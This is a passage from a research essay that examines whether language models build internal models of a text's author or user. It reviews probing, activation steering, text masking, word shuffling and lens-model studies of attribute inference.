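Here h is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The probe's accuracy is the share of new texts it labels correctly. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the attribute.

### Probing for the user of a chatbot

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They studied Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't find real chats labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations. Each prompt assigned the imaginary user one attribute and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

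Chen and colleagues then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained separate probes for each layer on the 5,120 activations at the last word. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

Accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But a model that only summed word weights could produce the same rise. The added sentence always ends with the same word, so that word's activations start out with no information about the user. The model's layers have to bring in any estimate from earlier in the conversation.

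The probes also recovered guesses that the chatbot wouldn't state. When Chen and colleagues asked it for the user's gender, it declined in 88% of the conversations. In one example, the middle layers pointed to the correct gender and the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

Nineteen people then chatted with the system while a dashboard displayed the probes' estimates. Average accuracy across age, gender and education improved as the conversations went on, reaching 78% after six turns. But all 19 people had university degrees, all but two were under 35, and 11 were women. If nobody was over 64, calling everyone a university-educated adult woman would have averaged about 86% across the same three attributes, higher than the probes.

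Some of the errors looked like stereotyping. One woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, and another asked for camping ideas. The probes classified both as men with only some schooling.

The best result came from real Reddit comments. Chen and colleagues applied the gender probe they had trained on imaginary users to five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. Without further training, it reached 85% accuracy, with men and women weighted equally. The word-count classifier trained on the PAN texts reached only 57% on blogs. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but the probe evidently relied on something more general than the vocabulary of the invented chats.

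### A word counter can pass the same test

Suppose that a model did nothing except assign each word a fixed list of numbers, e(w), and average these lists over a text of n words. A linear probe on the result would compute

θ · h = (1/n) × Σ θ · e(w)

Each word adds a fixed amount, θ · e(w), to this sum wherever it appears in the text, so the probe would be a word-count classifier. Real models do much more than average word vectors, but the example shows why we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a probe has found a representation of the user or a running total of word cues.

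The obvious check is to train a word-count classifier on the same texts. Garg (2026) did this in *How High Is 0.6?* with the conversations that Chen and colleagues released. His classifier used the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character strings, and no language model.

| Attribute | Largest group | Word-count classifier | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
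| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

All four differences are within the margin of error. Garg calls the accuracy available from simple features of the input the "floor", and measures how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full text allows, which Garg sets to 100% here. The floor is 92%, so a gender probe can beat the floor by at most eight percentage points.

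Probes can pass this check. Garg also examined probes for whether a statement is true. A classifier trained on the wording of statements about which number is larger scored 49% on statements about Spanish translations, which is chance level. The published probes scored 97%, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and perfect accuracy.

The gender and age probes had little room to outperform the word counter on the imaginary users, because GPT-3.5 and Llama were instructed to make the user's gender or age show. Garg concludes that the conversations can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The word counter had also partly learned the style of the model that wrote the chats. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy on gender fell to 76%. A probe tested in the same way would have had more room to outperform it.

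Another check addresses a different problem, which is that a probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label and training the probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned the labels beforehand, so any success comes from the probe. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

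If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be only seven points, and it might mostly be memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that such control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so memorising each word's label is the best strategy. Control tasks are also limited for studying author attributes. The link between "husband" and women authors is real, not random, so a probe that relied on a tally of such words could still be highly selective. A control task therefore can't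 replace the comparison with word counts.

### Changing the estimate

A probe may find information that the model never uses. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gave a small Llama model requests in two styles associated with gender, signed with a man's or a woman's name. Probes could identify the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, but only the style affected the answers, and the model encoded style much more strongly. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found something similar for a source's authority. Probes could still read it when the subject changed from countries to American states, but altering it there barely affected which source the model followed.

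Experimenters can test whether a model uses an estimate by changing its activations while leaving the text alone. They choose a direction v, such as the weights of a probe, and replace an activation vector h with h + Nv, where N sets the strength. Chen and colleagues did this in ten layers of Llama 2 Chat, using 30 questions for each attribute. They pushed the estimate towards opposite kinds of user, such as a woman and a man, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which user. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

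The directions that worked best came from a second set of probes, which were trained at the end of the user's last message and were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. Pushing along the more accurate probes' weights succeeded for only 80% to 93% of the questions, so the best direction for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

Many of the questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, invited a personal answer, but some effects were less predictable. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the experimenters set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change on the dashboard asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one.

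The model's estimate of the user therefore affected its answers, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. But the estimate could still have been a total of word cues. If the model added up words typical of poorer users and adjusted its advice to the total, changing the total would change the advice in the same way.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more compact representation in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They first recorded each model's own multiple-choice guesses about users on 13 attributes, from gender to emotional state. They then learned one transformation that compresses the activations after a conversation into 128 numbers, and another that inserts those numbers into a copy of the model that never saw the conversation. They trained both transformations until the copy gave the same guesses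 as the original, so the 128 numbers had to carry the information about the user.

In Llama 3.1, changing these numbers switched the model's guess to a chosen value 78% of the time. A change of the same size to the ordinary activations did so 21% of the time, and a random change 13%. The model's guesses about the other attributes changed 37% of the time. The model may keep its estimates consistent with one another, or the experimenters may have disturbed several unrelated estimates at once. Holmov and colleagues don't report whether the other guesses changed in sensible directions.

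This study treated the model's own guess about the user as the right answer, whether or not the guess was true. It can therefore show that a model holds an estimate and uses it, but not that the estimate is accurate.

### Tracking the hidden state of a simple process

If the argument from next-word prediction is right, training should make a model infer whatever produced the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on processes simple enough that they could calculate exactly what the model should infer. They used hidden Markov models, which move between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols.

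One of their illustrations is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and then 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1 and then 0, either could be the random digit, with equal probability. The two cases contain the same digits but call for different conclusions about the hidden state (the position in the cycle), so counting digits isn't enough.

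The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities it should assign to the hidden states. If η is the current list and T(x) is a table giving the probability of each move that produces symbol x, the new list is

η′ = η T(x) / [sum of the entries of η T(x)]

This is Bayes' theorem applied one symbol at a time. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For Mess3, the main process in the study, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

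Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They fitted a linear regression to predict the correct belief states from the network's 64 activations. Its predictions closely reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

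In another process, two random bits come before a third that depends on whether they match. As in the random-digit example, different belief states often give the same odds for the next bit, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) and followed differences in next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had retained information that was useful only for later predictions.

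These results are good evidence that training on prediction can produce a structured estimate of a hidden cause. Shai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that users of a language model could be part of such a process, in which case the model would have to infer both who the user is and what state that user is in.

This test is much harder to run with human authors. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens. Nobody knows the hidden states or transition probabilities of a person writing about a night shift, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief state and look for it. Shai and colleagues expect that a language model would have to compress its beliefs, because the full set wouldn't fit in its activations. It might keep little more than the strongest cues. Shai and colleagues also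 didn't test whether their networks used the representations they found.

Counting words is sometimes enough to produce a correct belief state. If an author's attribute never changes, and the words are independent once we know the attribute, the update rule reduces to naive Bayes, which needs only word counts.

### Signs of a single model of the author

The author-modelling reading would gain support if very different kinds of evidence changed the same representation. For example, "I'm a nurse", a complaint about the ward and a remark about night shifts should all change the same estimate of the writer's occupation.

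In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on three open models, using only introductions in which users either stated an attribute or revealed nothing. They then tested the probes on conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. When the topics were stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probes on Google's Gemma 2 labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. The probes had seen no such topics in training, so the association between the topics and the group must have come from the language model. But the probes may have detected only that the conversation was about Asian food, rather than any inference the model had made about the user.

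The models also gave too much weight to stereotypes when users had already stated their gender. After conversations about interests associated with another gender, the probes on Llama 3.1 gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. A sensible reader who knows a user is a man wouldn't change their mind because he likes designing clothes, but adding up weak cues could easily produce this error.

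Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit cues about a user transferred poorly to natural conversations, with macro-F1 falling from about 0.98 to about 0.4. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better to explicit cues, scoring 0.58 to 0.72, so the two kinds of evidence seem to affect partly overlapping representations.

Other tests on real users also produced modest results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on Gemma and Llama models mostly beat the majority baseline when predicting users' demographic attributes, but only in some of the later layers. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gave a model written profiles of 1,500 readers and tried to recover the genre each had reviewed most. A probe was right 45% of the time, but always answering "romance" would have been right 53% of the time.

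A model of the author should also affect otherwise unrelated predictions, such as a nurse's income and the next mention of patients. If experimenters changed the represented occupation, these predictions should change to fit the new job, and a random change of the same size shouldn't have that effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual neurons behind such guesses. In one example, a user who enjoys lifting weights asks for a biographical summary, and the model fills in "Male". Tracing the neurons involved might show whether "weights" leads directly to "Male" or first changes an estimate that also affects other guesses.

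To model an author's mind, a language model must also represent the author separately from the other people in the text. If a 20-year-old student quotes her grandmother at length about sore knees and the price of bread in 1960, adding up word cues would make the student seem older with every sentence. A model with separate representations would attribute the old age to the grandmother and still infer that the student is young, and changing the grandmother's age wouldn't change its guess about the student's.

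The user studies didn't test this separation directly, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. When Holmov and colleagues inserted a representation of a different user into the model, the protagonist of a story it wrote changed too. The model may have adapted the story to its reader, or it may use some of the same activations for the user and for characters.

Activation patching, which replaces activations only at chosen words, could help separate these possibilities. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses it to separate how a model represents a text from how it answers when asked whether a human wrote it. Here, an experimenter could replace only the activations at the grandmother's words with those from a version in which she is 40, then check whether the model's estimate of the student's age changes.

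## Removing content or word order from the text

Outsiders can't patch the activations of commercial models such as GPT-5.4-mini or Claude, because the companies don't give access to those activations. But anyone can change the input text. In an ablation, an experimenter removes one kind of evidence from the text, such as the topic words or the word order, and checks which guesses the model still makes.

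### What a surviving guess shows

Suppose a text contains both "my husband" and "when I was pregnant", and a model guesses that a woman wrote it. If we delete "my husband", the guess will probably stay the same, because the other phrase is enough. An unchanged guess therefore shows that the remaining text was sufficient, but the model may still have used the deleted words when they were present.

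The result is also ambiguous if the model can no longer guess the fact from the edited text. Removing useful words will hurt both a system that adds up cues and one that uses those words to build a picture of the author. The edited text may also be so unlike the model's training data that the model handles all of it badly. To check for this, experimenters can damage the text equally in another way, such as masking the same number of random words.

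A classifier can guess an author's gender without seeing any of the author's words. *Bleaching Text* (van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues, 2018) replaced every word in a set of tweets with abstract features such as its length, frequency, and pattern of vowels and consonants. "Doritos", for example, became "07" for length and "CVCVCVC" for its consonants and vowels. A linear classifier trained on these features still identified the author's gender correctly 68.7% of the time, averaged over five languages, compared with 80.5% for one trained on the original words and character strings.

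That classifier did not model authors, so correct guesses from text with all its content removed are not evidence of author modelling. They don't rule it out either, because people who can understand an author well still use surface cues when they have nothing else. Dutch speakers who knew no Portuguese guessed the gender of Portuguese Twitter users correctly 58.7% of the time, perhaps from emoji and punctuation.

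A milder ablation removes only what people explicitly state about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then had the same model guess each user's gender, age group and country from the remaining messages. Weighted F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores weighted by group size, was 0.76 for gender, 0.51 for age and 0.86 for country.

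The score for country is less impressive than it looks because the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not about where someone lived. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names, and many of the Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese, which would hint at their country. The gender result is better evidence that weaker cues remain after the obvious ones are removed, but both explanations predict that.

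### Keeping only function words, feelings and style

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, removed far more. They asked language models to label authors as high or low on each Big Five trait, first from the full text and then from a masked version. The mask kept function words, punctuation, emoji, and words from published lists for emotion, swearing and styles of thinking. It replaced everything else, including all numbers, with underscores. In one essay, "I'm living my life the way I want to" became "I'm _ my _ the _ I _ to".

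They used three collections of texts, each with the authors' own questionnaire results:

- single Facebook statuses by 164 people, averaging 17 words
- introductions that 226 graduate students had posted on a course forum, averaging 89 words
- 2,468 of the standard student essays, averaging 672 words

Harbison and Goel tested five models on the full texts: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models gave similar results on a sample of 226 essays, so they ran only GPT-5.4-mini on the whole essay collection. The table shows how well its labels matched the essay writers' own.

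| Trait | Correlation, full essays | Correlation, masked essays | κ, full essays | κ, masked essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.124 | 0.145 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.220 | 0.121 | 0.220 | 0.119 |
| Extraversion | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.144 |
| Agreeableness | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| Neuroticism | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.044 | 0.026 |

The correlation for conscientiousness fell by almost half, which is too much to be chance with so many essays. The correlation for agreeableness didn't change, and the smaller drops for extraversion and neuroticism could be due to chance. Conscientiousness may have fallen more than agreeableness because masking removes talk of coursework and deadlines but leaves swearing and warm words. Park and colleagues found that words like "damn" and "wonderful" strongly influenced their classifier's predictions of agreeableness.

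Masking removed about 30% of the words in the essays. Harbison and Goel report no control in which they masked the same number of random words, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy for conscientiousness came from having less text. But masking just as many words didn't make the guesses about agreeableness less accurate, so the amount of text probably isn't the whole explanation.

The correlation can stay the same even if the model labels some authors differently. It could have judged agreeableness partly from stories about friends in the full essays, then relied more on swear words once those stories were gone. Comparing each author's two labels would test this.

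In the student introductions, only extraversion showed a consistent signal before masking. After masking, its median correlation across all ten combinations of model and prompt fell from about 0.18 to 0.09, and the number of statistically detectable correlations fell from seven to two. GPT-4o-mini had one of the larger drops, from 0.226 to 0.062. The forum had asked students about their hobbies, so many mentioned sports or friends, and the mask hid most such words.

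The Facebook correlations disappeared after masking, but only four of 50 had been statistically detectable before it, and we would expect two or three by chance. The masked comparison used only GPT-4o, which had three of those four. When researchers pick the highest of many noisy results and measure again, the new result is usually lower, whatever they did to the text. The masked statuses also had only about ten words left, including about two from the emotion and thinking lists.

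### Why the weak agreement matters

A correlation can be statistically detectable in 2,468 essays and still be almost useless for judging one person. About half the essay writers were high on each trait, so chance agreement was about 50% whatever the model answered, and

accuracy = (1 + κ) / 2

GPT-5.4-mini was right about conscientiousness about 61% of the time on full essays and 56% on masked ones. For agreeableness, masking made little difference. The model was right about 57% of the time on both versions, which is about seven percentage points better than a coin toss.

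κ also shows when a model gives nearly everyone the same label. If half the authors are high on a trait and the model calls a share q of them high, then

κ = 2 × √(q(1 − q)) × r

r and κ are equal when the model calls half the authors high, and κ falls further below r as the model favors one label more. For neuroticism, r was 0.115 but κ was only 0.044, which implies that the model gave about 96% of the essays the same label. The formula also explains why κ for openness rose after masking while the correlation fell slightly. The more common label's share fell from about 84% of the essays to about 70%, so the labels became more balanced without becoming more informative.

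These weak scores suggest that the model hardly inferred personality, so we can't learn much from the ablation about how models make such inferences. GPT-3.5 guessed the gender of dating-site users far more accurately, and masking might affect those guesses very differently.

### The reasons that models give

Asking a model which evidence it used would be easier, but a model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the answer. Harbison and Goel cite Turpin and colleagues and Jacovi and Goldberg on this problem. They also cite Madsen and colleagues for the more hopeful point that such explanations may carry some information when we look at many of them together.

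Harbison and Goel read GPT-4o-mini's reasons for its extraversion labels on all 226 student introductions. When the prompt asked only for a justification, half of the explanations mentioned the student's circumstances or topics, such as sports. When the prompt told the model to judge only by writing style, word choice and language patterns, that share fell to 32%. Neither prompt led to consistently better guesses across the models. The instruction changed the reasons GPT-4o-mini gave, but it may not have changed the evidence the model used.

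The model also gave similar reasons for correct and incorrect guesses. With the simpler prompt, its explanations mentioned sports and fitness 14 times for correct "high" labels and 14 times for wrong ones. In one case, the model correctly called a student extraverted, citing the student's enjoyment of sports and time with friends. That reason sounds sensible, but the model might have given the same label without those words, and we would have to remove them to find out. One person sorted all the explanations, so another reader might have counted them somewhat differently.

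Stated reasons are more convincing if they predict a model's mistakes. Zaman and Garimella found four recurring stereotypes in 600 explanations. Llama associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with young people. Its errors fit these stereotypes. It labelled half the women as men, often took Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, and correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over. This is good evidence that the stereotypes affected its guesses in general, though it doesn't show that any particular explanation was faithful. We would expect a model that adds up cues to apply broad associations like these even to people they don't fit.

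### Letting the model choose what to remove

In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked a language model which signs of a trait to look for in a text, then had it mark the passages that showed those signs. They deleted the marked passages and asked the model to judge the trait from what was left. If the model had relied on the deleted passages, and they were informative, its accuracy should have fallen.

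Removing the marked passages hardly lowered the models' accuracy. On the student essays, GPT-4o's average accuracy over the five traits was 57% both before and after. The averages for five other models changed by four percentage points or less, and two of them went up. Bhandarkar and colleagues concluded that the marked passages had little effect on the models' judgements.

GPT-4o's labels changed much more than its average suggests. The published results imply that it labelled about 85% of the authors as high in openness when it read the full essays, but only about 36% after the deletions. For conscientiousness, the share fell from about 61% to 11%. Bhandarkar and colleagues found that models changed 20% to 40% of their decisions when details such as the wording of the prompt varied, but random changes wouldn't nearly all go in the same direction.

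So the passages GPT-4o had marked did affect its judgements. They made it more likely to rate people as open or conscientious, but they were poor evidence of how those people had described themselves. Without them, GPT-4o correctly identified more of the people who were low on a trait and fewer of those who were high. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the passages had no effect.

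The method also depends on the model marking the right passages. In one example, an author describes feeling deeply for a father in pain, and ChatGPT marked this as evidence for "lack of empathy" while explaining that the author does show empathy. Bhandarkar and colleagues accept such passages because evidence against a trait is still relevant to it, but deleting them could push a guess in either direction. LEX-EC avoids this problem by fixing its word lists in advance, although those lists may leave out words that the model relies on.

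Researchers can also change a text's style while keeping most of its content. Sourati and colleagues had language models rewrite people's texts, then tested how well classifiers could still predict the writers' personalities. The F1 score for conscientiousness fell from 0.65 to 0.59, where random guessing gave 0.51, and openness and neuroticism showed similar drops. Roughly half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing, or a little more, remained after the style changed, so neither style nor content seems to carry all the evidence. However, the study tested trained classifiers, and the rewriting may have altered some of the content.

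### Shuffling the words

Shuffling tests the word-count explanation more directly than masking, which removes words, because it keeps every word and destroys only the order. If a language model only adds up single words, shuffling shouldn't change its guesses, but if it works out who is speaking and how the people in the text are related, shuffling should make its guesses worse on texts where the order matters.

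Models still do well on many language tasks when the words are shuffled. *Out of Order* (2020) lists earlier studies in which models were insensitive to word order in reading comprehension, dialogue and essay scoring. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), reasoning models scored between 62% and 90% on competition mathematics problems when given worked solutions with all the words shuffled, and less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. However, the models only had to extract an answer from the solution, and shuffling doesn't remove it.

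A model that does well on scrambled text isn't necessarily ignoring word order. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, argue that the order is often redundant. We can still tell who ate what when "the dog ate the bone" is scrambled. They found that after scrambling, models almost always gave the same answer about whether a film review was positive. When the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the order carried real information, their answers matched the original ones only about as often as they would by chance. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) likewise notes that scrambling hurts performance far more on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

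Attribute inference probably depends on word order only for some texts. "Husband" and "pregnant" suggest a woman in almost any order, but the sentence about the daughter and the boss is useless once its words are shuffled. A high average score on shuffled texts could therefore mean only that most texts in the test didn't require word order.

Searches of recent preprints found no study that shuffled the words of people's texts and then asked a language model for the author's gender, age or personality. Several studies come close. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which language model had written a text, and shuffling the words made little difference. But those texts came from language models, which have habits such as opening an answer with "certainly", rather than from people. *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using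 Expressive Narrative Stories* (2024) shuffled the order of sentences but kept the word order within each one. This changed the accuracy of models that detect depression and anxiety by less than two percentage points in most tests, but many scores were so close to 100% that the test had little room to show a benefit from understanding the story.

The closest experiment is about literary style. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained language models to name the author of single sentences from novels by 27 writers, and to identify the genre of sentences from another set of books. They then removed various features from sentences in novels the models hadn't trained on. On intact text, their two largest models, Flan-T5 XL and Llama 3, did better than a word-count classifier at both tasks. With the words shuffled, Flan-T5 XL did worse than the classifier at both.

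That result rules out that Flan-T5 XL was only counting words, because shuffling would not have hurt a pure word counter's performance. Memory doesn't explain the result either, because before this training Flan-T5 XL could name the author of only one sentence in the authorship test. But a model could recognise how Dickens builds a sentence without being able to infer his age. Flan-T5 XL had also trained only on intact sentences, so part of the drop may have occurred because the shuffled ones were unfamiliar.

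Hicke and Mimno compared masking common function words, such as "the" and "of", with masking the same number of random words, a control that LEX-EC lacks. Masking function words hurt both models badly, but masking random words hurt Flan-T5 XL slightly more and Llama 3 clearly more. Without this control, they would have overestimated how important function words are, compared with other words, in revealing an author's style.

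### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would start with about 2,000 people who have reported their age, gender and personality, and a few hundred words by each, written too recently to be in the model's training data. Researchers would give the same language model four versions of every text: intact, with the sentences shuffled, with three-word pieces shuffled, and with all the words shuffled. They would compare its inferences with those of a word-count classifier trained on other people's writing.

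The three-word pieces matter because cue counting can include phrases. In a study of next-word prediction, *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021), shuffling all the words in distant context removed 84% of the information that a model could use, while shuffling intact three-word pieces removed only 50%. Much of the value of word order was evidently in short phrases. The main explanations make different predictions for attribute inference:

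| Version of the text | Adding up single words | Adding up short phrases as well | Structured model of the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | No change | Almost no change | Worse where one sentence depends on another |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | No change | Slightly worse | Worse where longer relations matter |
| All words shuffled | No change | Worse | Worse where any relations matter |

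The researchers could measure how much of the model's success depends on order as

(accuracy on intact text − accuracy on shuffled text) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

If a model guessed gender correctly for 86% of people from intact text and 80% from shuffled text, about a sixth of its advantage over chance (50%) would depend on word order. With 2,000 people, that difference of six percentage points would be easy to detect. If shuffling changed whether the guess was right for 10% of them, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.7 percentage points.

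Some of the loss would occur because shuffled text is unfamiliar to the model. To estimate how much, the researchers could train a second copy of the model on shuffled texts by other people. If this copy recovered most of the lost accuracy, the words alone had contained the information, and the original model had done worse only because it wasn't trained on shuffled text. The researchers would also need to check that shuffling hides the order, because a model may infer what a scrambled phrase meant. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models often explain a scrambled expression correctly even when they can't restore its exact wording.

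Average accuracy would still not distinguish a model of the author from a large store of phrases, because both should lose some accuracy. The test needs texts on which the two should make different mistakes, such as the post by the student who quotes her grandmother. A system that adds up words or short phrases should overestimate the student's age even from the intact post, while a system that keeps the two women apart should do so only after shuffling mixes their words.

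## Separating linear cue use from the rest of a model's judgement

Shuffling and masking damage the text, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the damage itself. Psychologists who study human judgement have a method that leaves the text intact. They record a judge's guesses, fit a weighted sum of cues to them, and work out how much of the judge's accuracy that sum explains. The method needs only the texts, the guesses and the right answers, so it also works for commercial language models.

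### The lens model

The method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared judgement to looking at the world through a lens. We can't observe a stranger's temperament directly, so we pick up cues to it and combine them into a guess. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the lens model with the study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes also cited. In that study, the cues were nine biopsy features, the guess was a doctor's severity rating, and the truth was the patient's survival time.

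Researchers fit two regressions to the same list of cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the judge's guess. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting "lens model equation", which dates from 1964:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's guesses and the truth.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
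- R_s is the correlation between the judge's guesses and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it is high if the judge weights the cues as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors, meaning the parts of the truth and of the guesses that the weighted sums leave unexplained.

The term before the plus sign is the accuracy that comes from adding up the listed cues, and the term after it is the accuracy from anything else.

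Psychologists call R_s "consistency", because people who apply the same rule differently from one day to the next get a low value. The name is misleading for a language model, which can give the same answer every time and still have a low R_s if its answers depend on something that isn't on the list of cues.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a language model rates the extraversion of a large group of authors, and researchers use a list of 50 words as cues. The words predict the authors' questionnaire scores (R_e = 0.40) and the model's ratings (R_s = 0.70). The word weights for the two predictions match fairly well (G = 0.80), and the model's ratings correlate with the questionnaire scores at r_a = 0.30.

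The linear part is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.224, about three quarters of the model's accuracy. That leaves 0.076 for the rest. The two square roots multiply to 0.917 × 0.714 = 0.655, so C is 0.076/0.655, or about 0.12.

A C of 0.12 is hard to tell from zero in a small study. Researchers would need roughly 300 more authors than cues to detect it statistically. If the model's accuracy were above R_e, which is 0.40 here, they would know that C was positive without calculating it, because no weighted sum of the listed cues can be more accurate than R_e.

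The example also shows that a judge with a positive C can still be less accurate than a formula. The weighted sum that best imitates the model would have an accuracy of G × R_e = 0.32, slightly higher than the model's own 0.30. It loses whatever C contributed, but also the noise in the model's ratings. Replacing a judge with such a formula is the bootstrapping that Dawes described. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that bootstrapping worked better when the truth was an objective fact than when it was a test score.

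### Cues left off the list

Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C can differ from zero because the researchers have omitted a cue, or because the judge uses a listed cue in a non-linear way, so C is not a reliable measure of how much a language model understands about authors. Suppose that extraverts use more exclamation marks and the list of cues contains only words. A model that judged extraversion only by counting exclamation marks would then have a positive C.

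Park and colleagues' study of Facebook users shows how much a missing source of information can matter. On average, friends' ratings correlated with users' own scores at 0.32, and the word-based classifier's predictions correlated with those scores at 0.39. The friends' ratings and the classifier's predictions correlated with each other at 0.24. If we treat these averages as results for a single trait and use the classifier's prediction as the only cue, the friends' C is about 0.25. The friends had met the users, which gave them information that a list of words couldn't supply.

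The list of cues must therefore be long, covering words, phrases, punctuation, topics and text length, since anything left out may turn up in C. But a long list makes overfitting worse. *Represented but misread* used 34 properties of 300 short messages to predict whether a person or an AI had written each one. R_e was 0.56 on the messages used to fit the regression and 0.40 on new ones. Even 34 meaningless cues would give an R_e of about 0.34 on the messages used for fitting.

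A better approach is to train a word-count classifier on thousands of other authors and use its score as the only cue. C is then the correlation that remains between the language model's guess and the truth after controlling for that score. If the classifier has found the best possible weights, no other weighting of the same words can add anything, so a language model that only weighs words would have a C of zero. But if the classifier was trained on too few authors, the language model could get a positive C just by having better weights for the same words.

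### How large C is for human judges

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks such as predicting a student's grades or a company's sales. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the average C was 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation gives about 0.51 for the linear part and about 0.02 for the rest. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average C of 0.08 from earlier research and leave C out of their analysis because it is usually small.

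These averages are probably too low for our purposes. Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as zero for the many papers that didn't report it. In most tasks, experimenters also gave the judges a list of cues with their values, so the judges had little other information to use. The average C was 0.03 in those tasks, but 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find the cues themselves, as anyone reading a text must. Karelaia and Hogarth think these judges relied on information that the researchers hadn't included. C was also higher in tasks with experts (0.17) than with novices (0.03), perhaps because experts know of cues that a researcher wouldn't think to list.

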